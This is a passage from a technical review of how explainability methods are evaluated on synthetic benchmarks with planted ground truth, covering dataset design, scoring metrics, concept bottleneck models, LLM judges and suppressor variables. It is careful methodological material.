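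Making the outcome depend on interactions between features can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tested boosted trees, a linear model and two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a labelled table as input and predict new rows without further training. They gave the signal four times the variance of the noise, so a perfect model could explain 80% of the variation in the outcome. When the outcome was a weighted sum of features, the two foundation models explained about 78%. When it depended only on products of features, they explained 53 to 58%, and the boosted trees explained 25 to 40%. Accuracy as low as the trees' would already give users reason to doubt an explanation of the model.

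Label noise is easy to misjudge, because a flipped test label counts against a model that gives the right answer. Suppose a model predicts the original label correctly with probability a, and we flip each test label with probability ε. The measured accuracy is then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

When each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.25, a perfect model scores 75% on average. Ayad and colleagues' tree reached 72% on some of the noisy datasets, which corresponds to 94% on the original labels. With about 200 test records, even a perfect model could easily score 72% by chance. Prediction was therefore much easier than the raw number suggests, and testing on unflipped labels would have made this obvious. Label noise also limited accuracy on the nonlinear dataset in *AGOP-IxG*, so the gap between 85.1% there and 92.1% on a linear dataset does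 not mean that the network learned the nonlinear rule less well.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on XAI-Bench. They found that explanation quality dropped as the number of features grew, especially for LIME, and that exact methods became impractical beyond ten features. Correlation between features affected quality more than the choice of method did.

Designers can also grade properties that affect only the explanation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) spaces the true importances evenly between a minimum and 1, and raises the minimum from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8. This brings the importances closer together, so a small error can more easily change their order, and LIME's rankings became less stable. They were also generally less stable with ten features than with five. For images, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* includes very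 small shapes because coarse heatmaps tend to cover them with a large blob, even though the classifiers still predict well.

### Designing the series

The simplest series of datasets varies one property and keeps the rest fixed. *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) does this with 200 records of 20 features. One experiment raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 4 and keeps the correlations fixed. Another fixes the noise at 2 and raises the correlation between the signal features and the other features from 0 to 0.6.

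In practice, changing one property often changes another. Loncour wanted one class of texts to contain no telling word, so he replaced the name with a random common word. The models detected that the word didn't fit the sentence and gave it the highest importance, so the replacement became a new clue. In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's simulations, going from 10 to 50 features also raises the number of basic signals from 2 to 10. The total signal strength stays the same, so each signal becomes weaker. A drop in explanation quality could therefore come from having more features or from having more, weaker signals.

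After testing each property alone, designers should test properties in pairs, because two changes that are harmless separately may do harm together. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested all 48 combinations of two sample sizes, two feature counts, three correlations and four kinds of formula. They scored how well each model identified the features that add information beyond the others, with 1 as a perfect score. The foundation models usually did about as well as the boosted trees, but an average over all the settings would have hidden an exception. With 1,000 records, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made only of products of features, the foundation models scored 0.67 and 0.57, while the trees averaged 0.75.

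Every series must also hold either accuracy or signal strength fixed, since the two usually cannot both stay the same. Clark and colleagues chose accuracy, trying 20 signal strengths for their Tetris images and keeping those that gave an average accuracy of at least 80%. The final accuracies still ranged from about 86% to 100%, and some versions needed a signal so strong that the pieces were far more conspicuous than objects usually are in real images. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) instead fixes signal strength, by setting the variance of the noise to the same multiple of the signal's variance for every formula. Fixing accuracy is better for finding out whether users could be misled without warning, while fixing signal strength is better for isolating the effect of a property. In both cases, readers need to see how the other quantity varied.

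A series also needs several random seeds, because datasets, trained models and many explanation methods all involve chance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the variation that comes from training from the variation that comes from the explainer's own random sampling. Suppose we generate D datasets, train M models on each and run the explainer R times on each model. The variance of the average score is

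$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_M^2}{DM}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{DMR}$$

where the three σ² terms are the variances due to the dataset, the training and the explainer. Running the explainer a thousand times on one model shrinks only the last term. AGOP-IxG used four seeds and changed the dataset, model and attribution run with each, so its error bars combine all three sources. Repetition has its limits too. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen repeated each setting 50 times, and their rank correlations for Shapley importance still had a typical standard error of 0.026, so a difference of a few hundredths in one setting means little. Designers should also use several types of model, or they may mistake the weakness of one type for a property of the explanation method.

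The series should start with a level so easy that any sound method must pass. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies such levels by pairing synthetic data with models whose behaviour is known, similar to unit tests in software. If a method fails at this level, it makes sense to check the code and settings before trying harder ones.

The series should also include a level with no signal. Ayad and colleagues removed the signal by flipping half of the labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. The tree's importance scores still had to add up to 1, and in one dataset all of the importance went to the feature that was never in the rule. Scores at this level show what an explanation looks like when there is nothing to find. If a method still picks out the planted features better than chance, the test has a flaw. For instance, a heatmap method that always highlights the centre would score well on images whose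 objects usually appear there.

When an outcome depends only on products of independent features that each average zero, no feature helps on its own, so the correct importance of each is zero even though the model has something to learn. For this case, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen summed the absolute values of the importances each model produced and divided the total by the outcome's variance. The results were 0.07 and 0.32 for the foundation models and 1.7 to 6.5 for the boosted trees. Part of this gap may be unfair to the trees, which reused settings chosen for the full set of features when learning from only one.

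### A stress test that lost its accuracy

*Reliability-Oriented Evaluation of Explanation Signals under Real and Synthetic Stress Tests*, a 2026 preprint by Alshanti, illustrates why these precautions matter. According to its abstract, explanations can become less reliable "even when predictive performance remains strong". Alshanti trained a logistic regression and a random forest on each dataset and compared their five most important features. Agreement is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share m features score m/(10 − m).

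The easiest shortcut dataset has 2,500 records and 19 features, including a shortcut that predicts the label in training. Two harder variants add noise and make the shortcut useful mainly in combination with other features.

| Dataset | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy shortcut | 0.959 | 0.946 | 1 |
| Harder, mild version | 0.790 | 0.806 | 0.571 |
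| Harder, strong version | 0.540 | 0.628 | 0.266 |

Agreement falls sharply, but so does AUC. In the strong version, the logistic regression barely beats guessing because an ordinary logistic regression cannot learn interactions, so its top five features are mostly noise. Two random lists of five out of 19 features would have an average agreement of about 0.16. The reported agreement of 0.266 comes from five runs, so the difference could easily be luck. These steps show that models that fail to learn a task disagree about it, which users could already have guessed from the AUC.

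The easy dataset comes closer to showing a hidden failure. When Alshanti reversed the shortcut in the test data, the forest's explanation changed much more than it did in the stress test on a dataset without a shortcut. But the forest's predictions also changed more, by an average of 0.20 compared with 0.06, and a faithful explanation should change when the prediction does.

The real datasets fit the abstract's claim better. On breast-cancer data, both models had an AUC of 0.994, but their agreement was only 0.167. On wine data, the AUCs were above 0.997 and the agreement was 0.571. However, two lists of five features can only have an agreement of 0, 0.111, 0.25, 0.429, 0.667 or 1, so neither agreement figure can come from a single pair of lists. Both could be averages over five runs. For example, three runs with one shared feature and two runs with two would give 0.167. But the procedure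 in Alshanti's supplement compares only the first run of each model. Even if the figures are correct, they cannot show which explanation is wrong, if either is.

A better version of the synthetic test would strengthen the interactions in steps without adding noise, and adjust the signal to keep both AUCs near 0.95. It would replace the logistic regression with a model that can learn interactions. It would also compare each list with the planted features as well as with the other list.

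### Tracing failures with concept bottlenecks

Explanations can also use concepts instead of scores for pixels or columns. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as whether a skin lesion has streaks, and then uses them to predict the label. Users can correct a wrongly predicted concept, which should make the final prediction more accurate if the concepts work as intended.

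Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built synthetic benchmarks for these models in *Measuring What Matters*. One contains two types of fictional robots, and the designer sets the rule that links body parts to type. Users can choose between images, text and tables, change how often each part appears, and control which concepts the annotators label and how accurately. In one experiment, the team changed only the concepts and kept the same robots. The table gives accuracy before and after correcting all the concepts a model was uncertain about, averaged over ten seeds. ProbCBM is a variant that represents each concept as a probability distribution.

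| Source of the concepts | Standard model, before → after | ProbCBM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% → 92.0% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Annotators who saw a limited sample | 77.6% → 85.7% | 86.1% → 86.1% |
| The annotators' list, labelled by an AI model | 71.9% → 53.6% | 82.1% → 73.8% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% → 64.1% | 83.0% → 68.7% |
| Single words chosen by an AI model | 74.2% → 68.4% | 84.9% → 71.2% |

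With the standard model, poor concepts lower the initial accuracy by 10 points or more, so users have a warning. The problem is much harder to notice with ProbCBM. Its initial accuracy drops by only 2 points between the first and last rows, but correcting its concepts raises accuracy by 3 points in the first row and lowers it by 14 in the last.

To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's concept predictions to yes or no and fed them back in. Rounding did not change which concepts the model predicted as present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been using the exact decimal values of their predictions, which contain extra information about the image. The concepts a user sees therefore did not fully explain the label.

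Other failures came from the data. The annotators' sample included only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the missing shapes. With every concept corrected, the standard model classified 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest correctly. With concepts from the true rule, it classified 91% and 93% correctly, so the missing concepts explain most of the gap. A variant called CEM, which passes extra image information to its final stage, could in principle have made up for the missing concepts, but it recorded the unfamiliar shapes in a form that its final stage had not learned to use. A simple classifier trained on CEM's internal values for the unfamiliar feet recovered their general shape 99% of the time, but classifiers trained on the familiar feet recovered it only 30 to 90% of the time.

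An accuracy check can even favour the worse model. The standard model could not detect knees in the images, so a practitioner might reasonably prevent it from counting knees as evidence against a type. This restriction raised accuracy before corrections. But knees were in fact evidence against that type, and the knee concept needed correcting most often. Correcting every concept raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points with the restriction, compared with about 8 without it.

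The second benchmark asks models to check handwritten Sudoku boards, using 27 concepts that record whether each row, column and block is valid. Designers can adjust the difficulty by changing the image resolution. Even if each concept is wrong only 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of boards will have at least one wrong concept, and at 3% the share rises to 56%. Skirzyński and colleagues let the models decide only the boards on which they were confident enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy. When the resolution fell from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, the share of boards that the standard model could decide without help fell from 80% to 59%. They tested only these two resolutions, which is too few to tell whether the decline is gradual or sudden.

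## Scoring explanations and checking the scores

Once designers have planted the correct features and trained a model, they need to score how well an explanation matches those features. Researchers use several scores, and which of two explanations comes out better can depend on the score they use.

### Five scores

Suppose a dataset has ten features and only the first three determine the label. Two explanations each divide 100 points of importance among the features. Explanation A misses feature 3. Explanation B finds all three true features but gives the most points to feature 4, which is irrelevant.

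| Feature | 1 (true) | 2 (true) | 3 (true) | 4 | 5 to 10, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misses a true feature | 50 | 40 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B: marks a false feature | 25 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 0 |

The simplest score is the precision among the top k features, where k is usually the number of true features. A's top three are features 1, 2 and 4, and B's are 4, 1 and 2, so both score 2/3. With this k, a false feature replaces each true feature missing from the top k, so the score cannot measure missed true features and included false ones separately.

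AUROC over features is the AUC from the first section with features in place of records. It is the probability that a random true feature has more importance than a random irrelevant one, with ties counting half. If G is the set of true features, N the set of irrelevant ones and sᵢ the importance of feature i, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|N|}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in N}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[s_i=s_j]\Bigr)$$

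The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. In A, features 1 and 2 win all their pairs and feature 3 loses all its pairs, so the score is 14/21 = 0.67. In B, each true feature loses only to feature 4, so the score is 18/21 = 0.86, which makes B better by this measure.

The share of importance inside the true region reverses that order:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in G}s_i}{\sum_{i} s_i}$$

A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.60. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced this score for heatmaps. It requires non-negative importances, so testers often take absolute values first and lose whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

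Wilming and colleagues use precision at 90% specificity. They lower a threshold as far as possible while keeping at least 90% of the irrelevant features below it, then calculate what share of the features above it are true. The ten-feature example is too small for this score because it has only seven irrelevant features. One above the threshold would leave only 86% below, so none can be above it. A then gets 2 out of 2, while B has nothing above the threshold because feature 4, which is irrelevant, ranks first.

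For images, Clark and colleagues also use the earth mover's distance, which takes into account how far the importance lies from the correct place. It treats the importance as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to move it into the true region, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance. They divide this cost by the largest distance between any two pixels, δ_max, and subtract the result from 1:

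$$\text{EMD score} = 1-\frac{\text{cost}(s, G)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

In a 64 × 64 image, δ_max is about 89 pixels. If the true region is a single pixel and all the importance is ten pixels away, the share inside the region is 0 but the EMD score is 0.89. This leniency is reasonable for blurry heatmaps, but it makes poor explanations look good. For example, importance spread evenly over the whole image would score about 0.73 if the true pixel is in the centre and 0.45 if it is in a corner.

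All these scores also depend on choices that readers may overlook. For their complex questions, Arras and colleagues drew four regions, each containing the previous one. The smallest holds only the objects that the question singles out, and the largest holds every object in the scene. The share of importance inside the region can only rise as the region grows. They also tried ten ways of combining the importances of a pixel's red, green and blue values, and reported the best one for each method and score. Users without a ground truth could not make that choice, so their explanations would probably be somewhat worse.

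### Missed features and false marks

Many authors consider B's mistake worse than A's. A model may ignore some of the planted features, so an explanation that leaves one out may still be faithful. But by the data-based standard, B's mark on feature 4 is wrong whatever the model does. Wilming and colleagues chose precision at 90% specificity for this reason, and Arras and colleagues chose the share inside for a similar one.

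This argument depends on not knowing whether the model uses a feature. When label reassignment or a hand-built network proves that it does, leaving the feature out is an error too. Omissions also harm some users more than false inclusions do. An auditor looking for sex discrimination can tolerate an explanation that wrongly marks the applicant's postcode as well as sex, but may miss the discrimination if the explanation leaves out sex. An explanation that put all its importance on one pixel in the true region would get a perfect score for the share of importance inside that region, so testers should report that share together with a score that falls when features are missing.

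### What a score has to beat

Dembinsky and colleagues review 41 groups of metrics, few of which come with a threshold for a good score. They recommend comparing explanations with random or naive ones instead.

Random importances give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. For top-k precision and the share inside, the chance level is the fraction of features that are true, which is 0.3 in the ten-feature example. In the Tetris images with fixed pieces, the true region includes the positions of both pieces, or 512 of the 4,096 pixels if we ignore the blur. In the version with moving pieces, Clark and colleagues use a single smaller piece of 64 pixels. A share of 12.5% would therefore be no better than chance in the first version and eight times chance in the second. Rescaling makes the two easier to compare:

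$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

An explanation can beat chance without reflecting anything about the model, because planted objects often stand out from their background. Clark and colleagues therefore included three baselines that don't use the model: the raw image and two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters, which measure how abruptly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. If an explanation scores no higher than these baselines, its score is no evidence that it identifies what the model relies on.

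On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of the 16 explanation methods in their tests with moving pieces and in the XOR version. This is probably because smoothed noise changes slowly across the image, while the pieces have much sharper edges. *Feature salience* (2026) found that five popular attribution methods behaved much like edge detectors on images with watermarks. For ordinary photographs, always pointing to the centre of the image is another useful baseline, and Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did well.

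### Reading a curve of score against difficulty

Wilming and colleagues raised the signal weight λ₁ from 0 to 0.08 in four equal steps and generated 100 datasets at each level. With no signal, the classifiers and the explanations both performed at chance. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect and the best explanation methods approached an AUROC of 1. LIME and permutation importance had levelled off at about 0.6.

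The flat slope is the important part. If the explanations had been poor only because the signal was weak, they should have kept improving as the predictions did. Other methods succeeded on the same data, so the information was there to find. However, slopes are comparable only within a series, because a designer can make any curve look steeper by taking larger steps in difficulty.

Testers may also find it useful to identify the difficulty level at which a method stops beating chance, or the best baseline that ignores the model. They should choose in advance how large a lead counts. If any statistically significant lead counts, a method will seem to keep its lead at harder levels just because testers ran more seeds. They should also recompute the baselines at every level, since a change such as smoothing the background may help an edge detector but hurt the explanations.

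The spread across seeds limits what we can conclude from the curve. Suppose a method's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.1 between datasets. With five datasets, the standard error of the mean is about 0.045, and a mean of 0.6 would not differ significantly from 0.5. With 100 datasets, the standard error is 0.01 and the difference is clear. The spread also matters because a mean of 0.75 could come from explanations that are all mediocre, or from a method that is perfect on half the datasets and useless on the rest. Users of the second method would not know whether it worked on their own data.

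Averaging can also hide errors in single explanations. For the curves above, Wilming and colleagues averaged LIME's importances over all the validation images before scoring them, which removes much of the random error. LIME's explanation of a single prediction may therefore be less accurate than its curve suggests.

### Testing the scores

When researchers have no ground truth, they often judge an explanation by changing the input and observing the model's output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common such scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are sufficiency, which measures whether the output stays the same when only the words marked by the explanation remain, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether the output drops when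 those words are deleted.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations differently. Suppose a model starts with a 0.5 probability that a film review is negative, adds 0.3 if the review contains "awful" or "terrible" or both, and adds 0.1 if it contains "slow". A review with all three words gets 0.9. One explanation marks "awful" and another marks "slow". Keeping only "awful" gives 0.8 and keeping only "slow" gives 0.6, so the first explanation has better sufficiency. Deleting "awful" changes nothing, because "terrible" is still there, but deleting "slow" lowers the output to 0.8, so the second explanation has better comprehensiveness.

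Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithful" leaves testers several choices, which they should justify by the explanation's purpose. In practice, faithfulness scores often conflict. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one score was often ranked lowest by another.

Scores that use a ground truth can fail too, and testers can check for this by deliberately damaging a correct explanation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with 18 scores for a different kind of explanation, a short text such as "pets" that describes which inputs activate a neuron. The scores compare the inputs that activate the neuron with the inputs that contain the concept. In one test, the team randomly deleted half the labels for a correct concept, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such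 as "dogs". In another, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animals". A sound score should fall in both tests.

Oikarinen and colleagues counted a score as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall for over 90% of neurons in every test, both with real neurons from vision and language models and with idealised neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Only five scores passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (IoU), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall, here the share of a neuron's strongest inputs that contain the concept, never fell when the team added labels. Researchers effectively measure recall whenever they show people a neuron's strongest inputs and ask whether the description fits.

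Most of the failures involved rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and we add 10 wrong labels to the 10 correct ones. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, and AUC falls by 0.0005, too little to count, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

A score that passes these tests is not necessarily much better in use. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how well each score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.877 on a scale where 1 is perfect. F1 and IoU, which had passed the tests, reached 0.814, only slightly above the 0.804 for precision, which had failed.

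We can easily damage a heatmap in the same way. For an image of 4,096 pixels with 64 true ones, a perfect map gives each true pixel an importance of 1 and every other pixel 0. The table shows the map's scores after we set the importance of half the true pixels to 0 and, separately, after we give 64 irrelevant pixels an importance of 1. We break ties at random.

| Map | Top-64 precision | AUROC | Share inside | Precision at 90% specificity |
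|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the true pixels missing | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 false pixels added | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

AUROC hardly changes when half of the marked pixels are false, for the same reason that AUC failed on rare concepts. It is a poor choice when the true region is small, especially for testers who care most about false marks. The share inside and the precision at 90% specificity do not account for missing pixels, by design.

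Precision at 90% specificity has a flaw that the table does not show. Many explanation methods give every pixel at least a little importance. If we add tiny, unequal importances to all the irrelevant pixels of the perfect map, 403 of them (10%) pass the lowest permitted threshold. The score drops to 64/467, or 0.14, although the true pixels still have by far the most importance. The score would be the same if those 403 irrelevant pixels outranked all the true ones, so the definition, taken literally, can fail to penalise the errors that Wilming and colleagues wanted to penalise.

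### Language models as judges

Some researchers now ask language models to rate explanations. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate the output of SHAP, LIME and three other methods from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including faithfulness. The model rated them in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user.

Mean faithfulness was 4.25 for explanations from synthetic datasets and 3.84 for those from real ones, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The ratings for real data come from only three datasets, so the gap may reflect those three more than real data in general. Within the synthetic data, ratings averaged over all the qualities varied only modestly. They were highest with 20 features, lower with 60 or 100, and slightly higher for nonlinear data than for linear data. Sample size made little difference.

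None of this shows whether the judge was right. A rating of 4.25 may be too high or too low, and steady ratings are a good sign only if the explanations really were equally good. If explanations got worse as features were added, as Alkhonini and Fkih found on XAI-Bench, a good judge's faithfulness ratings should have dropped as well. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues could have checked, because many of their synthetic datasets have exactly 20 informative features and fill the rest with noise. In the versions with 60 or 100 features, they could have calculated how much importance each explanation gave to the noise and compared that with its rating. (With 20 features, all of them are informative, so no explanation can mark a false one.)

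The judge may also have been unable to assess faithfulness at all. Its prompt described the task, the type of model and the explanation, and named the explanation method, but the judge could not run the model or inspect its weights. Differences between methods accounted for about 87% of the variance in the faithfulness ratings, and SHAP scored 2.23 points higher than LIME on average. SHAP's explanations may have been more faithful, but the judge may also have relied on what it had learned about the two methods in training.

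Comparisons with other measures do not establish whether the judge's faithfulness ratings are accurate. The ratings correlated at only −0.13 with a test that removes the most important features first. They correlated at about 0.75 with the stability of the feature rankings, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated. In a study with 48 people, human ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.69 across all the qualities. The correlation for faithfulness alone was 0.8, but this figure rests on four explanations, and a random ordering of four would reach at least 0.8 one time in six. Like the judge, the participants could not look inside the model being explained, so their agreement with the judge is evidence about plausibility.

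A better test would give the judge explanations with known errors, such as a SHAP explanation with its scores shuffled among the features or one mislabelled as LIME. *C2-Faith* (2026) did something similar with verified chains of written reasoning, either replacing a step at a known position with one that did not follow or deleting a known fraction of the steps. The judges were much worse at locating the bad step than at detecting that there was one, and they consistently overestimated how complete the shortened chains were.

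## Correlated noise and features that only cancel noise

A cook can find out how much flour is in a bowl by weighing the full bowl and subtracting the weight of the empty one. The empty bowl's weight is unrelated to the amount of flour, but the cook needs it for the subtraction. Similarly, a suppressor is unrelated to the label, but a model can use it to subtract noise. The more noise the model can subtract this way, the more accurate it becomes, and the more importance most explanation methods give to the suppressor.

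### The two-feature case

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduced the problem to two features and a label y that is −1 or 1 with equal probability:

$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = n_2$$

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ follow normal distributions with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The feature x₂ contains only noise, so a model that used it alone would do no better than guessing. But x₂ also carries information about the noise in x₁. If we know x₂, our best estimate of n₁ is c(s₁/s₂)x₂, and subtracting this estimate from x₁ gives

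$$f(x) = x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 = y + r$$

The remaining noise r has variance s₁²(1 − c²) and is independent of x₂, so x₂ cannot help any further. The best model therefore predicts 1 when f is positive and −1 otherwise, and its two weights have the ratio w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂. When y is 1, the model is wrong only if r falls below −1. With Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the accuracy is

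$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{s_1\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)$$

The table uses variances from the paper's own plots, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5.

| Noise correlation c | Accuracy of the best model | Share of absolute weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 96.9% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 99.98% | 55% |

A model that used only x₁ would have 86.8% accuracy in every row. As the correlation rises, the best model becomes almost perfectly accurate, while more than half of its weight moves to the feature that is unrelated to the label. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see the improvement but miss this shift in weight.

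The exact shares matter less than the trend, because they depend on the units. If we recorded x₂ in units ten times as large, its values would be ten times smaller and its weight ten times larger. At c = 0.8, its share would rise from 50% to 91%, with no change in the predictions. If we measured both features in standard deviations, its share at c = 0.8 would be 35%. Wilming and colleagues also give an example in which the suppressor's weight is about twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the highest-ranked feature doesn't solve the problem.

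### What the explanation methods give

For a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, and LIME's weights are roughly proportional to them, so both methods mark x₂ as important. Permutation importance and pixel-flipping instead measure how much worse the model performs without a feature. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values, while pixel-flipping replaces them with a neutral value, here zero.

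The pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. For x₂ this is

$$\text{Cov}(x_2, f) = c\,s_1 s_2 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0$$

The two terms cancel because the model has already removed everything in its output that varied with x₂. For x₁ the covariance is 1 + s₁²(1 − c²). (The paper's formula omits the 1, which comes from the label, but its zero for x₂ is correct.) At c = 0.8, the methods give these results:

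| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1.01 |
| Permutation importance, in points of accuracy lost | 46.9 | 16.0 |
| Pixel-flipping, in points of accuracy lost | 46.9 | 10.1 |
| Pattern | 1.29 | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues measure the losses as squared error instead of accuracy. Permutation importance and pixel-flipping then each give x₂ about a fifth of the total importance.

The pixel-flipping result matters because researchers often use pixel-flipping to grade other explanations. Suppose we add a third feature that is pure noise and that the model ignores. The pattern method gives zero to both x₂ and the new feature, but flipping x₂ lowers accuracy by 10 points, while flipping the new feature has no effect. A pixel-flipping test would therefore give the pattern method a lower score for not ranking x₂ above the new feature. Pixel-flipping is not a neutral test of how explanations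 treat suppressors, because it counts a feature as important if the model gets worse without it.

SHAP's results are easiest to see for a single record. Let c = 0.8, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. Here x₁ is exactly halfway between the two classes, so it gives no information about the label on its own. But x₂ suggests that the noise in x₁ was about −1, so x₁ would have been about 1 without that noise. The model's output is 1.01, and the probability that the label is 1 is 99.9%.

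Interventional SHAP, which treats the features as independent, gives all 1.01 points of the output to x₂ and none to x₁. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does the same. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared terms, which can't be right because a linear model's gradient is constant.) Observational SHAP takes the correlation into account. Revealing either feature first leaves the expected output at 0, and revealing the other then raises it to 1.01, so each feature gets 0.51.

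Even the version of SHAP that researchers call "true to the data" thus gives importance to a feature that is unrelated to the label. Wilming and colleagues credit the success of the pattern method and a few others to their use of correlations in the training data, but observational SHAP uses these correlations too, so the way a method uses them matters. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that the result for Shapley values may depend on how one defines the value of a set of features. One definition, which multiplies each feature's weight by its correlation with the label, gives x₂ an importance of zero.

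Counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would alter the prediction, also involve the suppressor. For the record above, the nearest point on the class boundary is about (−0.5, −0.5). To get there, we have to change both features by about the same amount, so a reader could easily conclude that x₂ is related to the label.

### Why marking a suppressor may be right

The main objection to calling these results errors is that the model does use x₂. In the record above, x₂ moved the prediction from even odds to near certainty, so an explanation that gave x₂ zero importance could not account for the model's confidence. Such an explanation would also hide a weakness, as with the typing error in a patient's sex. If the x₂ sensor broke and returned readings from other records, accuracy would fall from 96.9% to 80.9%, below the 86.8% of a model that had never used x₂.

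In their earlier paper on linear images, Wilming and colleagues accept that such information may be useful for debugging, but argue that one cannot understand a model without considering its training data. Since x₁ and x₂ are correlated, nobody can change one in the real world without changing the other. Tests that alter one feature at a time therefore give the model inputs that would never occur in normal use.

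This is a good argument that some scores are too large, but not that x₂ should score zero. Shuffling x₂ lowers accuracy by 16 points because it stops the model from cancelling the noise in x₁ and adds noise from another record. The true value of x₂ is smaller. A model trained with x₂ is 10 points more accurate on ordinary records than one trained without it. This comparison uses no unrealistic inputs, so x₂ does contribute to the predictions.

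The better argument for zero is that people misread the explanation, as in the example of the clinician and the patient's sex. Wilming and colleagues add that people can make the opposite mistake. A doctor who knows that a highlighted variable is unrelated to the disease may conclude that the model is unreliable, even though the variable makes it more accurate.

The data-based standard also has a sharp cutoff. Suppose x₂ contains a tiny trace of the label, so that x₂ = 0.01y + n₂. The best weights and the explanations hardly change. But x₂ is now statistically related to the label, so assigning it any amount of importance is no longer an error. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be completely unrelated to the label, and that the correct score is unclear when they are related.

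As a practical compromise, they suggest marking only features that the model uses and that are also related to the label. This would exclude suppressors, but also every pixel of the XOR images, where no single pixel is related to the label. It seems better to report separately whether the model uses a feature and whether that feature is related to the label. A doctor could then see that the model uses a patient's sex and that sex alone does not predict the disease.

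### Suppressors in a linear image

The linear image benchmark by Wilming and colleagues extends the two-feature case to images of 64 pixels (8 × 8). Each dataset has 800 images for training and 200 for testing. The signal consists of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor, whose strength varies at random, has blobs in the upper left and upper right corners.

The upper left corner corresponds to x₁, because signal and distractor overlap there, and the upper right corresponds to x₂, because it contains only the distractor. A classifier can read the label directly from the lower left corner, but it does better if it also uses the upper left and subtracts the upper right. The designers count any importance in the right half of the image as an error, since nothing there is related to the label.

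The pattern method and its relatives approached an AUROC of 1 at the strongest signal. LIME and permutation importance levelled off near 0.6, and SHAP scored in between. Wilming and colleagues used a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations, so its moderate score fits the two-feature result for observational SHAP.

The heatmaps show which errors lowered the scores. LIME and permutation importance gave the upper right corner about as much importance as the upper left. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the lower left corner, where the label is easiest to read, much less importance than the upper right. LRP passes a network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the neurons. Another reason for permutation importance's low AUROC is that it marks very few pixels, and AUROC penalises omissions. The methods differed less in precision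 at 90% specificity, but their order was similar.

In a harder version, Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left blob, so the classifiers could no longer avoid the distractor. Accuracy fell slightly, and the methods that had marked the suppressor marked it even more.

The pattern method's success is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark counts a pixel as correct if it varies with the label, and the pattern method measures how each pixel varies with the model's output. When the model is almost perfect, its output closely follows the label, so the method estimates nearly the same quantity that defines the right answer. As Wilming and colleagues say, we could get an equally good score by calculating each pixel's covariance with the label, without using the model.

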